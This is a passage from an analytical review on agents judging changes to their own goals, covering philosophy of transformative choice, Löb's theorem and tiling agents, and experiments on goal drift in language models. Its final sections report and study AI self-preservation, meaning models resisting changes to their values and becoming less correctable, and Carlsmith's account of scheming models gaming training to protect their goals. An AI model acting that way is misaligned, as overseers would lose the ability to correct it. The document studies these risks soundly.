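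Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, are more cautious. They conclude that people may be happy with whichever life-changing choice they make, so their own judgement doesn't single out one option. An independent measure of welfare might, though the two lives may be hard to compare. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, finds limits to justifying a choice by later approval when one person's decision shapes who someone else becomes.

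Requiring approval both before and after the upgrade amounts to applying the present-goal standard and giving the successor a veto. This protects the agent from a change it opposes now. Approval afterwards gives almost no protection on its own, since the hedonistic agent that rewrote its utility function would also have approved of the change.

### Big decisions

Pettigrew and Arntzenius both try to extend decision theory to changes of this kind. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, doubted that it extends so far. She compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. At the small end, people pick, as when they take one of several identical tins from a shelf. At the large end, they opt, which is her term for knowingly making a choice that will transform them and that they can't take back.

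Her essay, like Ullmann-Margalit's earlier *Opting*, contrasts opting with two other ways of changing. In converting, a change overtakes the person, often suddenly. In drifting, the person takes one small step after another without noticing that they add up to a big decision.

She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He approved of having his new preferences, though he hadn't wanted to have them before he became a father. She asks who is entitled to say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

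Ullmann-Margalit concluded that such choices may be closer to picking than to reasoned choice. Her account therefore gives no way to tell whether the man learned something or was corrupted. It distinguishes only between ways of changing, though someone who opts at least does so knowingly. The upgrade is a less puzzling choice than his, because the agent has a clear reason to prefer 10 units of A to 6. People find these cases difficult partly because they suspect the changed person might be right.

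### Aspiration

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire new values gradually instead of through a single decision. Her example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music, but who may have to bribe herself with chocolate to stay awake through a symphony.

The student has some sense that the music is valuable, but she knows that her grasp of its value is poor. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, because they anticipate a value that she will appreciate properly only later. If she got a good grade but ended up indifferent to music, she would think the class had failed. Stigler and Becker's listener, by contrast, has a fixed taste for music appreciation and just gets better at producing it.

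Callard's account weakens Paul's dilemma by spreading the change over time. The student doesn't have to value the finished experience before she begins, because each week of listening teaches her a little more about it. She gives her later self some authority, since she treats her present taste as something to improve, but she also does the work of becoming that self.

A drug that made someone love music overnight would leave her as approving of the change as if she had worked to appreciate music. Callard counts a change of values as learning if the person's own growing grasp of a value guides it. But a recruit to a cult may also work hard, feel that each stage reveals more than the last, and end up grateful. To tell learning from indoctrination, we have to say whether there was anything valuable to grasp, and the recruit's experience can't settle that.

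An agent that wants only A can't aspire to want B, because it has no sense that B is worth wanting. A value learner whose final goal is to make whatever its designer wants is closer to Callard's student, because it knows that it doesn't fully understand that goal. However, the goal itself never changes.

### An agent that cannot predict its successor

An agent that makes itself much more intelligent may be unable to predict what its successor will do, since that would take abilities similar to the successor's. If so, it is like the person considering Dracula's offer, and its successor's approval would be no better evidence than a vampire's.

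The agent might still be able to try the change first. Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein discussed small steps as a way of coping with hard decisions. But a trial helps only if the right self decides whether to continue.

Suppose an agent can refuse an upgrade and get 10 units of A, or accept it and have an even chance of getting 20 units or of having its goal replaced and getting only 4. Accepting yields an average of 12 units. The agent could instead try the upgrade first, which uses up 1 unit and reveals which kind of upgrade it is. If an unmodified copy of the agent makes the final decision, it keeps the good upgrade and reverses the bad one, so the trial yields an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 14 units. If the upgraded agent decides, it keeps even the bad upgrade, because by then it approves of its new goal. The trial then yields an average of only 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 11 units,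 which is less than accepting the upgrade without a trial.

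## Whether an agent can check that its successor shares its goals

An agent that tries out an upgrade before accepting it can catch only the faults that show up during the trial. A more cautious agent might accept only modifications that it has proved would serve its goals.

### Rewriting only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a second routine that searches for such proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which takes account of the computing resources used. When the routine finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program,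 including the proof searcher.

The machine evaluates each rewrite with its current utility function, so it applies the present-goal standard, but it also requires a proof that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. The value of leaving the code alone includes whatever the search might find later, so the machine doesn't automatically accept the first improvement it finds. Suppose it finds a rewrite that would yield 12 units of A but end the search. If another day of searching would use up 1 unit and lead to a rewrite that yields 15, leaving the code alone is worth 14. No valid proof can then show that the first rewrite is better, so the machine keeps searching.

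The drawback of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is that it passes up every rewrite it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some contrived environments the machine would never find a rewrite it could justify. He argues that this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt faster algorithms because they did well in tests, so a machine that required proof might improve more slowly than one that didn't.

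### Löb's theorem

The improvements such a machine can't prove may include one of the most useful, a successor that keeps acting on its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds a slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on. *Tiling agents*, a forum entry on the subject, explains that in a purely logical setting, the first agent's trust in the later ones means proving that their conclusions will be true.

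Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe by the standard of its goals. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system, but thinks faster. It can't predict such a successor's actions one by one, so it has to reason about them in general terms. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who noticed how hard it is to write characters cleverer than oneself. The agent's reasoning would go like this:

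1. The successor will act only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. The agent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. The agent hasn't seen those proofs. To conclude that the actions really will be safe, it needs the principle that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
3. The agent accepts only what it can prove in T, so it has to prove this principle in T.
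4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for a statement φ that it can prove anyway.
5. The agent can therefore approve the successor's actions only if it can already prove that each of them is safe.

A proof system can trust itself, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts the point, only when it already knows the answer.

Löb's theorem (1955) is surprising because believing one's own proofs seems harmless. The problem comes from sentences that refer to themselves. Let φ be the claim that turning off a reactor's cooling pumps is safe, and let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then φ."

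1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it has proved L. Together, these give φ. A proof of L would therefore lead to a proof of φ.
2. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself.
3. Now suppose T can also prove that if it proves φ, then φ is true. Combining this with step 2, it can prove that if it proves L, then φ is true.
4. But that is exactly the sentence L, so T has now proved L.
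5. By step 1, T can prove φ.

The argument works for any φ, so an agent that assumed in general that its own proofs were right could prove anything, including that it is safe to turn off the pumps. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that a machine considering a change to its code can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change.

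The successor is still as reliable as the agent that builds it, and someone reasoning with stronger axioms could see that. An agent that strictly follows its rule will refuse an upgrade that would have served its goals, so the immediate result is stagnation rather than value drift. Drift becomes a risk when the agent or its designer loosens the rule to get around the obstacle.

### What the remedies give up

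The simplest remedy is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. If we add to T an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, the new system can prove that T is reliable, but not that it is reliable itself. An agent that starts 100 levels above T can approve a line of 100 successors. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor of its own. Starting infinitely high doesn't help, because any descending series of such levels ends after finitely many steps.

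Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two ways for an agent to trust an endless line of successors. The first is an endless hierarchy of systems in which each trusts the next one up. Without some restriction, the bottom system could move its own proofs up a level, conclude that they were reliable, and become inconsistent. So each system trusts the next only on condition that the number of its level doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Mathematicians expect that no number does, and if they are right, the trust never runs out. But the agent has to believe that it will run out, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

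The second way uses a number k that the agent knows nothing about. As long as k is above zero, the agent can trust a successor's proofs after replacing k with k − 1. If the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the agent concludes that it is safe for k − 1. We can see from outside that k could be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors can be arbitrarily long. The agent can't see this, and has to settle for goals of the form "safe for the next k steps" instead of "safe". It is hard to say what k would mean to an agent that believed the theory.

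Weaver finds these constructions clever but nonstandard, and mentions the cruder option of letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. Weaver proposes replacing provability with a weaker notion called assertibility. A system that reasons about what it may assert can in effect verify its own soundness, but it gives up a familiar rule of logic, since it cannot assume that every statement is either assertible or not.

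The obstacle also affects agents that don't search for formal proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Löb's theorem holds for any agent that can consider self-referring sentences and satisfies three common assumptions about knowledge: it knows what follows from what it knows, it knows what it knows, and it knows whatever is provable. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy include all three assumptions, and become inconsistent if the agent also assumes that its knowledge or beliefs are true. The paper offers two logics that avoid this inconsistency, but any such logic has to weaken an assumption that seems harmless.

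A more natural concession is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that makes estimates from the arguments it has seen and revises those estimates when it sees better arguments. A reasoner that trusted itself would raise its estimate for a claim as soon as it was shown that a good argument for the claim exists, even if it hadn't seen the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the reasoner can revise the estimate later. The paper calls such self-trust plausible but doesn't prove that it is possible.

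*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), does contain a proof of this kind. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. If we treat these probabilities as the prices of bets, no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes to trust its later probabilities. Supposing that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives that statement a probability of roughly 90% or more now. This resembles Arntzenius's advice to defer to a future self that differs only in having more evidence.

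But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so an agent can't use it to decide how far to trust its successor on any particular day. The algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its successor's opinions still has to find out how the successor will act on them.

Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper choose actions by proving that they meet a condition, rather than by maximising utility. He also points out that AI began to succeed when researchers turned from logic to statistical learning. An agent that learns statistically needs no proof before it acts, so the Löbian obstacle won't stop it from modifying itself. But it must rely on weaker evidence about its successors, so it can be wrong about them.

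### Goals that lose their meaning

A successor can also inherit a goal word for word and be unable to apply it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc observed that a utility function usually refers to things in the agent's model of the world, which he called its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, those things may no longer appear in it.

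Suppose an agent wants there to be as many living trees as possible, and its model treats each trunk as a tree. It then learns that the 1,000 trunks in an aspen grove share one root system and are a single organism. Clearing the grove to plant ten oaks would increase the number of organisms by nine but reduce the number of trunks by 990. The agent's old goal doesn't favour either count, because the two were always equal in the old model.

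The test we applied to the hunter is hard to apply here, because the earlier agent's goals don't determine what it would prefer once it knew the new facts. Counting trunks and counting organisms are both consistent with what it wanted, so an agent that picks one hasn't just learned something or just changed its mind.

De Blanc proposed a mechanical solution for simple models. For each new state, the agent looks for the mixture of old states that behaves most like it, and gives the new state that mixture's average utility. Suppose a robot's old map of a corridor has a left end, worth 0, and a right end, worth 10, and its new map adds a middle. If the middle behaves half like each end, it is worth 5.

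The method can be used without knowing what the goal was for. This is an advantage but also a weakness, because how a thing behaves doesn't show why the agent valued it. A proof wouldn't help either, because an agent could prove that its successor had exactly the same utility function and still not know what the successor would do with an aspen grove. An agent whose permanent goal is to do what its designers want could ask them, but they may never have thought about it either.

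### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent with foresight never adopts a successor that does worse by its original goals. One might expect an almost perfect agent to adopt only slightly worse ones. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this depends on the kind of imperfection. They use the same model, with its discount factor γ, and compare four agents:

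- One makes choices that fall short of the best available by up to a fixed amount.
- One has a slightly wrong utility function.
- One has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment.
- One discounts the future too heavily.

The table applies their formulas to an agent with γ = 0.9 and shows the largest loss that each kind of imperfection could cause from a given step onwards.

| Imperfection | Loss from step 1 | Loss from step 45 | Total at stake |
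|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.1 worse than the best | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 a step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 10 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 20 |

Only the first loss grows. If ε is the most the agent can lose through its choices, as judged at the start, then the bound on this loss at step t is ε / γᵗ⁻¹, capped at the total at stake. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 2.36 at step 31.

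The growth comes from discounting, and a single bad handover can cause it. Suppose an agent works perfectly for 44 steps and then hands over to a successor that never achieves anything. Judged from step 45, this loses all 10 units. Judged from step 1, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the agent's plan is still within 0.1 of the best. An agent that was within 0.1 of the best in every situation and couldn't modify itself would stay that close forever.

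The other three agents choose perfectly by standards that are slightly wrong. The theorem for perfect agents therefore applies to them, and none will adopt a successor that does worse by the agent's own standards. Their errors can cause large losses, as the last row shows, but the losses are no worse at step 1,000 than at step 1. If an agent with one of these errors also chooses imperfectly, the losses again grow over time.

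Whether the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If it cares less about the distant future, it has lost at most 0.1 by its own goals, which is a minor failure under the present-goal standard. But as Tětek and colleagues observe, designers may add a discount factor only because long-term planning is hard to compute. The agent would then do almost perfectly by its discounted goals but eventually become useless to its designers.

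These are worst cases rather than forecasts, and nobody in the model corrects the agent from outside. An agent aware of its own fallibility may be no more reluctant to modify itself because, as Tětek and colleagues note, its reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* gives a more recent proof for agents that foresee their later choices imperfectly. The error from imperfect foresight does not grow over the course of the proof. If it lowers utility by at most 0.1 units for every available modification, then no modification appears more than 0.1 units better than staying unmodified. The agent may still modify itself for an apparent gain of up to 0.1, so the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

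### Successors that can no longer learn

An agent can also damage its ability to learn while improving its performance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that accepts an edit whenever it can prove that the edit raises its immediate utility. This learner is greedier than Schmidhuber's machine, which also considers what it might find later.

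Suppose the learner uses polynomial curves to sort points on a line into two groups, and has ten labelled examples. A curve of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten different points, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will classify an eleventh point correctly. If the learner's utility rewards a good fit, it may keep raising the degree anyway.

The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is 10 for curves of degree 9. Wang and colleagues call a family learnable if some number of examples is enough to get close to its best rule with high probability, whatever the source of the data. Their main theorem is that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the VC dimension of all the rules it could reach, taken together, stays below some fixed limit.

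The words "taken together" matter because limiting the VC dimension of each family separately would not be enough. A family that contains just one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a learner that could move from any such family to any other could reach every possible rule and would have no guarantee.

Wang and colleagues use the term "utility-learning tension" for the conflict between raising utility and staying able to learn. They prove that this tension can destroy learnability, but the proof assumes that the agent's utility rewards flexibility for its own sake and that a more flexible model family is always available. Without such a reward, an agent might still cross the limit past which learning is no longer guaranteed, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. An agent that crosses the limit may also still learn well, as large neural networks often do when worst-case theory offers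 no guarantee.

Their remedy is to accept an edit only if it keeps the learner within a family of models whose flexibility was capped in advance and reduces the error on separate test data by a clear margin. Suppose test results are within 0.02 of the true error rate, and the designer wants every edit to reduce the true error by at least 0.01. The measured error then has to fall by at least 0.05, because the measurements before and after the edit can each be off by 0.02. If the true error starts at 0.30 and can't go below 0.10, the learner can accept at most 20 edits.

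If an agent loses the ability to learn while it is still learning what to value, it is stuck with the goals it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent teachable if it can still absorb corrections after any modification it is allowed to make. They suggest that agents may have an instrumental reason to become less teachable, since corrections can interfere with their goals. For example, an agent might gradually give less weight to human feedback while continuing to perform well. As with the value learners discussed earlier, this depends on how the agent is designed.

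Their experiment, which used two simple classifiers that did not modify themselves, gives the idea only slight support. They trained one up to a fixed limit and the other well beyond it. The two had nearly the same accuracy, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training losses was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. When they gave both the same correction, accuracy on new cases improved by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

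The more useful proposal is a test in which the designers give the agent the same small set of corrections before and after an edit, and measure each time how much its behaviour changes on cases the corrections didn't cover. An agent that behaves well but hardly responds to the corrections would fail. The test doesn't require a proof about the successor's reasoning, but it can cover only a sample of the corrections people might later want to make.

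The test and the two gates protect an agent only while it can't rewrite them. An agent that gains from weakening a gate may do so, and another gate added to protect it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the gate outside the code the agent can edit, or allowing changes to it only if they preserve the same limits. The first option, like Weaver's restriction on which code a machine may rewrite, makes the agent easier to check by limiting its ability to modify itself.

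## What has been observed in people and in AI systems

Real agents may neither foresee changes in their values nor resist the ones that would work against their goals, though much of the theory so far assumes they do both. Psychologists have tested how well people foresee changes in themselves, and researchers have recently begun to study how AI systems keep, lose or defend their goals.

### How much people expect to change

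The best-known evidence about people comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which describes surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Most had visited the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some filled in a questionnaire as they thought they would in ten years, and others as they would have ten years earlier. Quoidbach and colleagues compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, the predictions of 30-year-olds and the memories of 40-year-olds both concern the decade between 30 and 40.

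At every age, people expected to change less than the older group remembered changing. This held for personality (7,519 participants), ten basic values such as security and success (2,717), and preferences such as a favourite food or best friend (7,130). The gap was largest for values, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.46, compared with 0.19 for preferences and 0.14 for personality. The "end of history" in the title refers to people's apparent belief that they have only just become the people they will remain.

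The memories might be wrong instead of the predictions. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey in which 3,808 adults had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own sample, agreement with present personality was 0.51 for remembered personality and 0.65 for predicted personality, which suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. But the American survey used a different test and didn't measure values.

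The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more serious problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Suppose someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points over the next ten years, but doesn't know which way. Their best prediction of their future score is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50. They seem to have predicted no change, although they expect a fairly large one. When readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed some of the data to account for this, most of the effect disappeared.

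The same problem affects the study of preferences. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, a person should expect two to change, but the best guess about each one is still that it will stay the same. Participants originally answered on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. The coefficient was only 0.06 on that scale, but rose to 0.19 when Quoidbach and colleagues reduced the answers to "same" or "different".

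One of their follow-up studies avoided the problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. People still expected less change than others remembered, but the study did not measure how much anyone actually changed.

Quoidbach and colleagues also tried to show that the illusion costs people money. In a study of 170 people, one group would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The other would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the second group knew what the band had done since, and might have disliked the later albums or already seen several concerts. The difference in price therefore doesn't show that the first group misjudged their future tastes.

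Young people may also be right to expect less change than they remember. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, but didn't expect this to continue. That roughly matches what happens to most people, since openness tends to rise until adolescence and then level off. But this can't fully explain the 2013 results, because those compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life.

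### Following the same people over time

A better test is to record people's predictions and later measure how much they changed. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) did this with 155 American college students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Averaged over all measures, participants underestimated the actual change by 0.72 standard deviations when predicting it and by 0.51 when remembering it. The 2013 surveys could detect only the difference between predicted and remembered change, which was just 0.18 standard deviations in this study.

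Most of the error came from people who failed to foresee changes for the worse. Among the students followed for a year, those whose personality scores fell lost an average of 12.3 points on a 100-point scale, after predicting a gain of 3.6. Those whose scores rose gained 13.1 points and had predicted 7.7. The same pattern appeared for values. People seem to plan for becoming kinder or more diligent, but not less so. Parfit's nobleman, who expected his ideals to fade and took precautions, would be unusual.

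These figures probably exaggerate the error. Someone who hasn't changed will still answer a questionnaire slightly differently a year later, and this counts as change. Predictions have less of this noise because people make them in the same sitting as their first answers. The only measure on which people didn't underestimate change was a ten-item personality test, which was also more reliable than the five-item version. Scores taken two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.92 on the ten-item test and 0.80 on the five-item one.

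Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, repeated the original comparison with students in Britain and Macau. In the study of values, 82 British and 135 Chinese students used a nine-point scale to rate the importance of ten values today and either ten years ago or ten years ahead.

| | Average change recalled | Average change expected |
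|---|---|---|
| British students | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The British students, but not the Chinese students, showed the usual gap between remembered and predicted change. Both groups predicted almost exactly the same amount of change and differed only in how much they remembered. Guo and Spina attribute this to the past feeling closer for the Chinese students. The gap is weak evidence of poor foresight if it can disappear while the predictions stay the same. The students were also only about 20, so they were comparing themselves with children of about ten.

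A longer dispute concerns life satisfaction, which isn't a value but has good data. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) compared the predictions of 2,390 American adults with their ratings nine years later. It found that 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed the same survey and concluded that people do underestimate change. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) replied that the answer depends on whether the direction of change is counted. If direction is ignored, satisfaction changed by 0.97 points on an 11-point scale, and people had predicted 0.82. If direction is counted, people had expected too much improvement.

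Each side seems to be right about its own question. For an agent planning around its future values, the direction of a change matters more than its size, and people seem to be worse at predicting direction.

A larger study suggests that people also underestimate how much others change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change in the population between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others. But in survey data on 166,971 people from four countries, average personality changed at least as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem. The study didn't cover values or ask people to predict changes in their own lives.

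The evidence suggests that people foresee some change in themselves but underestimate how much they will change, especially in ways they would dislike. This places most people between naive and sophisticated planners. None of these studies examined whether people would resist the changes if they foresaw them.

### Language models that lose track of a goal

Theories of rational choice apply to a change in an agent's goals only when the agent evaluates the change and then accepts or refuses it. They don't apply when an agent forgets a goal, because it hasn't decided to give the goal up. Most experiments on AI systems study goals that drift without the agent choosing the change, so they can show whether a goal is stable but not whether the agent judged a change by the right standard.

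Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before starting work, gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model then received news stories and investor emails in favour of a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score was the share of its budget that the model invested according to its original goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum.

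The experiment covered four models, with 20 runs per setting. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit. Telling the models to pursue only their assigned goal greatly reduced the drift. Models had more difficulty when they had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, although it was sometimes slow to sell its old stocks.

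Arike and colleagues suggest that the models were copying their own earlier behaviour, which is a simpler explanation than the possibility that an instrumental goal had become a final one. When they replaced a model's earlier messages with random text, longer stretches of random text led to more drift. Padding the conversation to the same length without any examples to copy had much less effect. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

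Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, using ten runs per condition. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a simulation in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Results from a second simulation, in which models decided the order of patients in an emergency room, suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

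This matters for successors because the model taking over sometimes followed a record of its predecessor ignoring the original goal, even though its own instructions stated that goal word for word. In a related test, most models could name the right goal and invested new money to serve it, but failed to sell the stocks their predecessor had bought for the wrong goal.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", where the goal is missing from the text the model is working with, from "binding drift", where the goal is there but the model loses the connection between it and the things it applies to. A model that can state its goal but keeps the wrong stocks looks more like binding drift. Repeating the goal would help with commitment drift but might not help with binding drift.

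In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had noticed the new instructions, so this isn't clear evidence of goal-content integrity. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new goal. If the models had been defending the profit goal, more reasoning would probably have made them better at it.

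A model that switches may not have changed its final goal. If that goal is to follow its instructions, a new system prompt changes only what the goal requires, much as a designer's request changes the beliefs of a well-built value learner. A model that departs from its instructions may also be keeping a goal it acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents are much more likely to break a rule in their system prompt if the rule conflicts with a strongly held value, such as security or privacy. Arike and colleagues similarly found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Some of what these experiments count as drift may therefore come from a deeper goal that has not changed.

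### Restoring an agent's description but not its memory

Agents that keep notes between tasks can change in ways that are hard to undo. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested this with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, whose written self-description told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which of these interactions to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

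A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security update when some relevant data was missing. The table gives the average scores.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
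| Original restored | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam restored the original self-description. The edit also reduced thoroughness, and 94% of that loss remained. Someone who checked only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

The experiment is very small, and Tallam left out an important comparison with an agent that met the same impatient users but kept its original description throughout. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, in which case the memories, rather than the edit, would explain the change. The edited agent may also have learned that its users like quick answers. That would change its beliefs about how to help them, not its final goals, and it would count as learning under the test we applied to the hunter.

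It isn't a clear case of chosen change either. The agent decided what to remember, but Tallam rewrote the description, and nobody asked the agent to consider how its memories would affect its later behaviour. A series of such decisions could change an agent's goals without the agent ever evaluating the overall change.

### Whether models object to changes in their values

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to the theories of choice because it examines how models rate changes to their own preferences. The researchers first estimated how much utility a model assigns to various outcomes. They then measured how it rated futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. A reversal is more severe if it overturns a stronger preference. The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between the severity of a reversal and the utility the model assigns to it. A low score means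 that the model tends to assign less utility to severe reversals than to mild ones.

The scores fell as models got larger. The present-goal standard would predict this for agents with clearer goals, since reversing a strong preference in a successor would do more damage than reversing a weak one. The paper concludes that the trend is concerning but doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

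The score is also an odd measure of willingness to change, because a correlation reflects the pattern of a model's ratings, not their level. Suppose two models rate three reversals as follows, compared with no change.

| Severity of reversal | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | −2 |
| 3 | −9 | −3 |

The first model strongly dislikes every reversal, but its ratings have a correlation of 0 with severity. The second only mildly dislikes them, but its ratings have a correlation of −1 with severity, so it gets the lower corrigibility score. A falling score therefore shows that models increasingly distinguish between small and large changes to their preferences, but not that they object more to changes overall.

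A model can also state a preference without giving anything up. Behaviour in training is better evidence, and Arike and colleagues note that some models have tried to prevent changes to their values during training without being told to.

### Whether guarding a goal would preserve it

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether a model's efforts to protect its goals from training would work. Training adjusts a model to earn more reward, so a model that wants to keep a different goal could try to earn as much as possible, in the hope that training would then leave that goal unchanged. In the most optimistic version, its goals would stop changing and training would improve only its abilities.

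Carlsmith doubts this, and gives the example of an altruist who has no interest in bricks. A trillionaire offers the altruist billions of dollars, which could go to good causes, to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. Meanwhile, a machine will adjust the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever leads to better stacking. The altruist would probably come to love well-stacked bricks and feel disgust at badly stacked ones, even though trying hard to stack well might seem to leave the machine only technique to correct.

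The optimistic version assumes that a mind stores its goals separately from its skills. If habits of attention and taste contribute to both, training can't improve the skills without affecting the goals. Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades to fund animal charities, while a similar machine makes the activist better at the job. The activist might still donate at the end, but would probably have become less sensitive to the animals nearby.

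Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a further difficulty, which arises even if goals and skills are separate. Suppose a model earns high reward only so that it can make paperclips after training. A model that aimed to make staples would have the same reason to earn high reward, so training would not favor either goal. The goal could drift from paperclips to staples without affecting the model's performance. If the paperclip model foresaw this, it would have little reason to pursue high reward.

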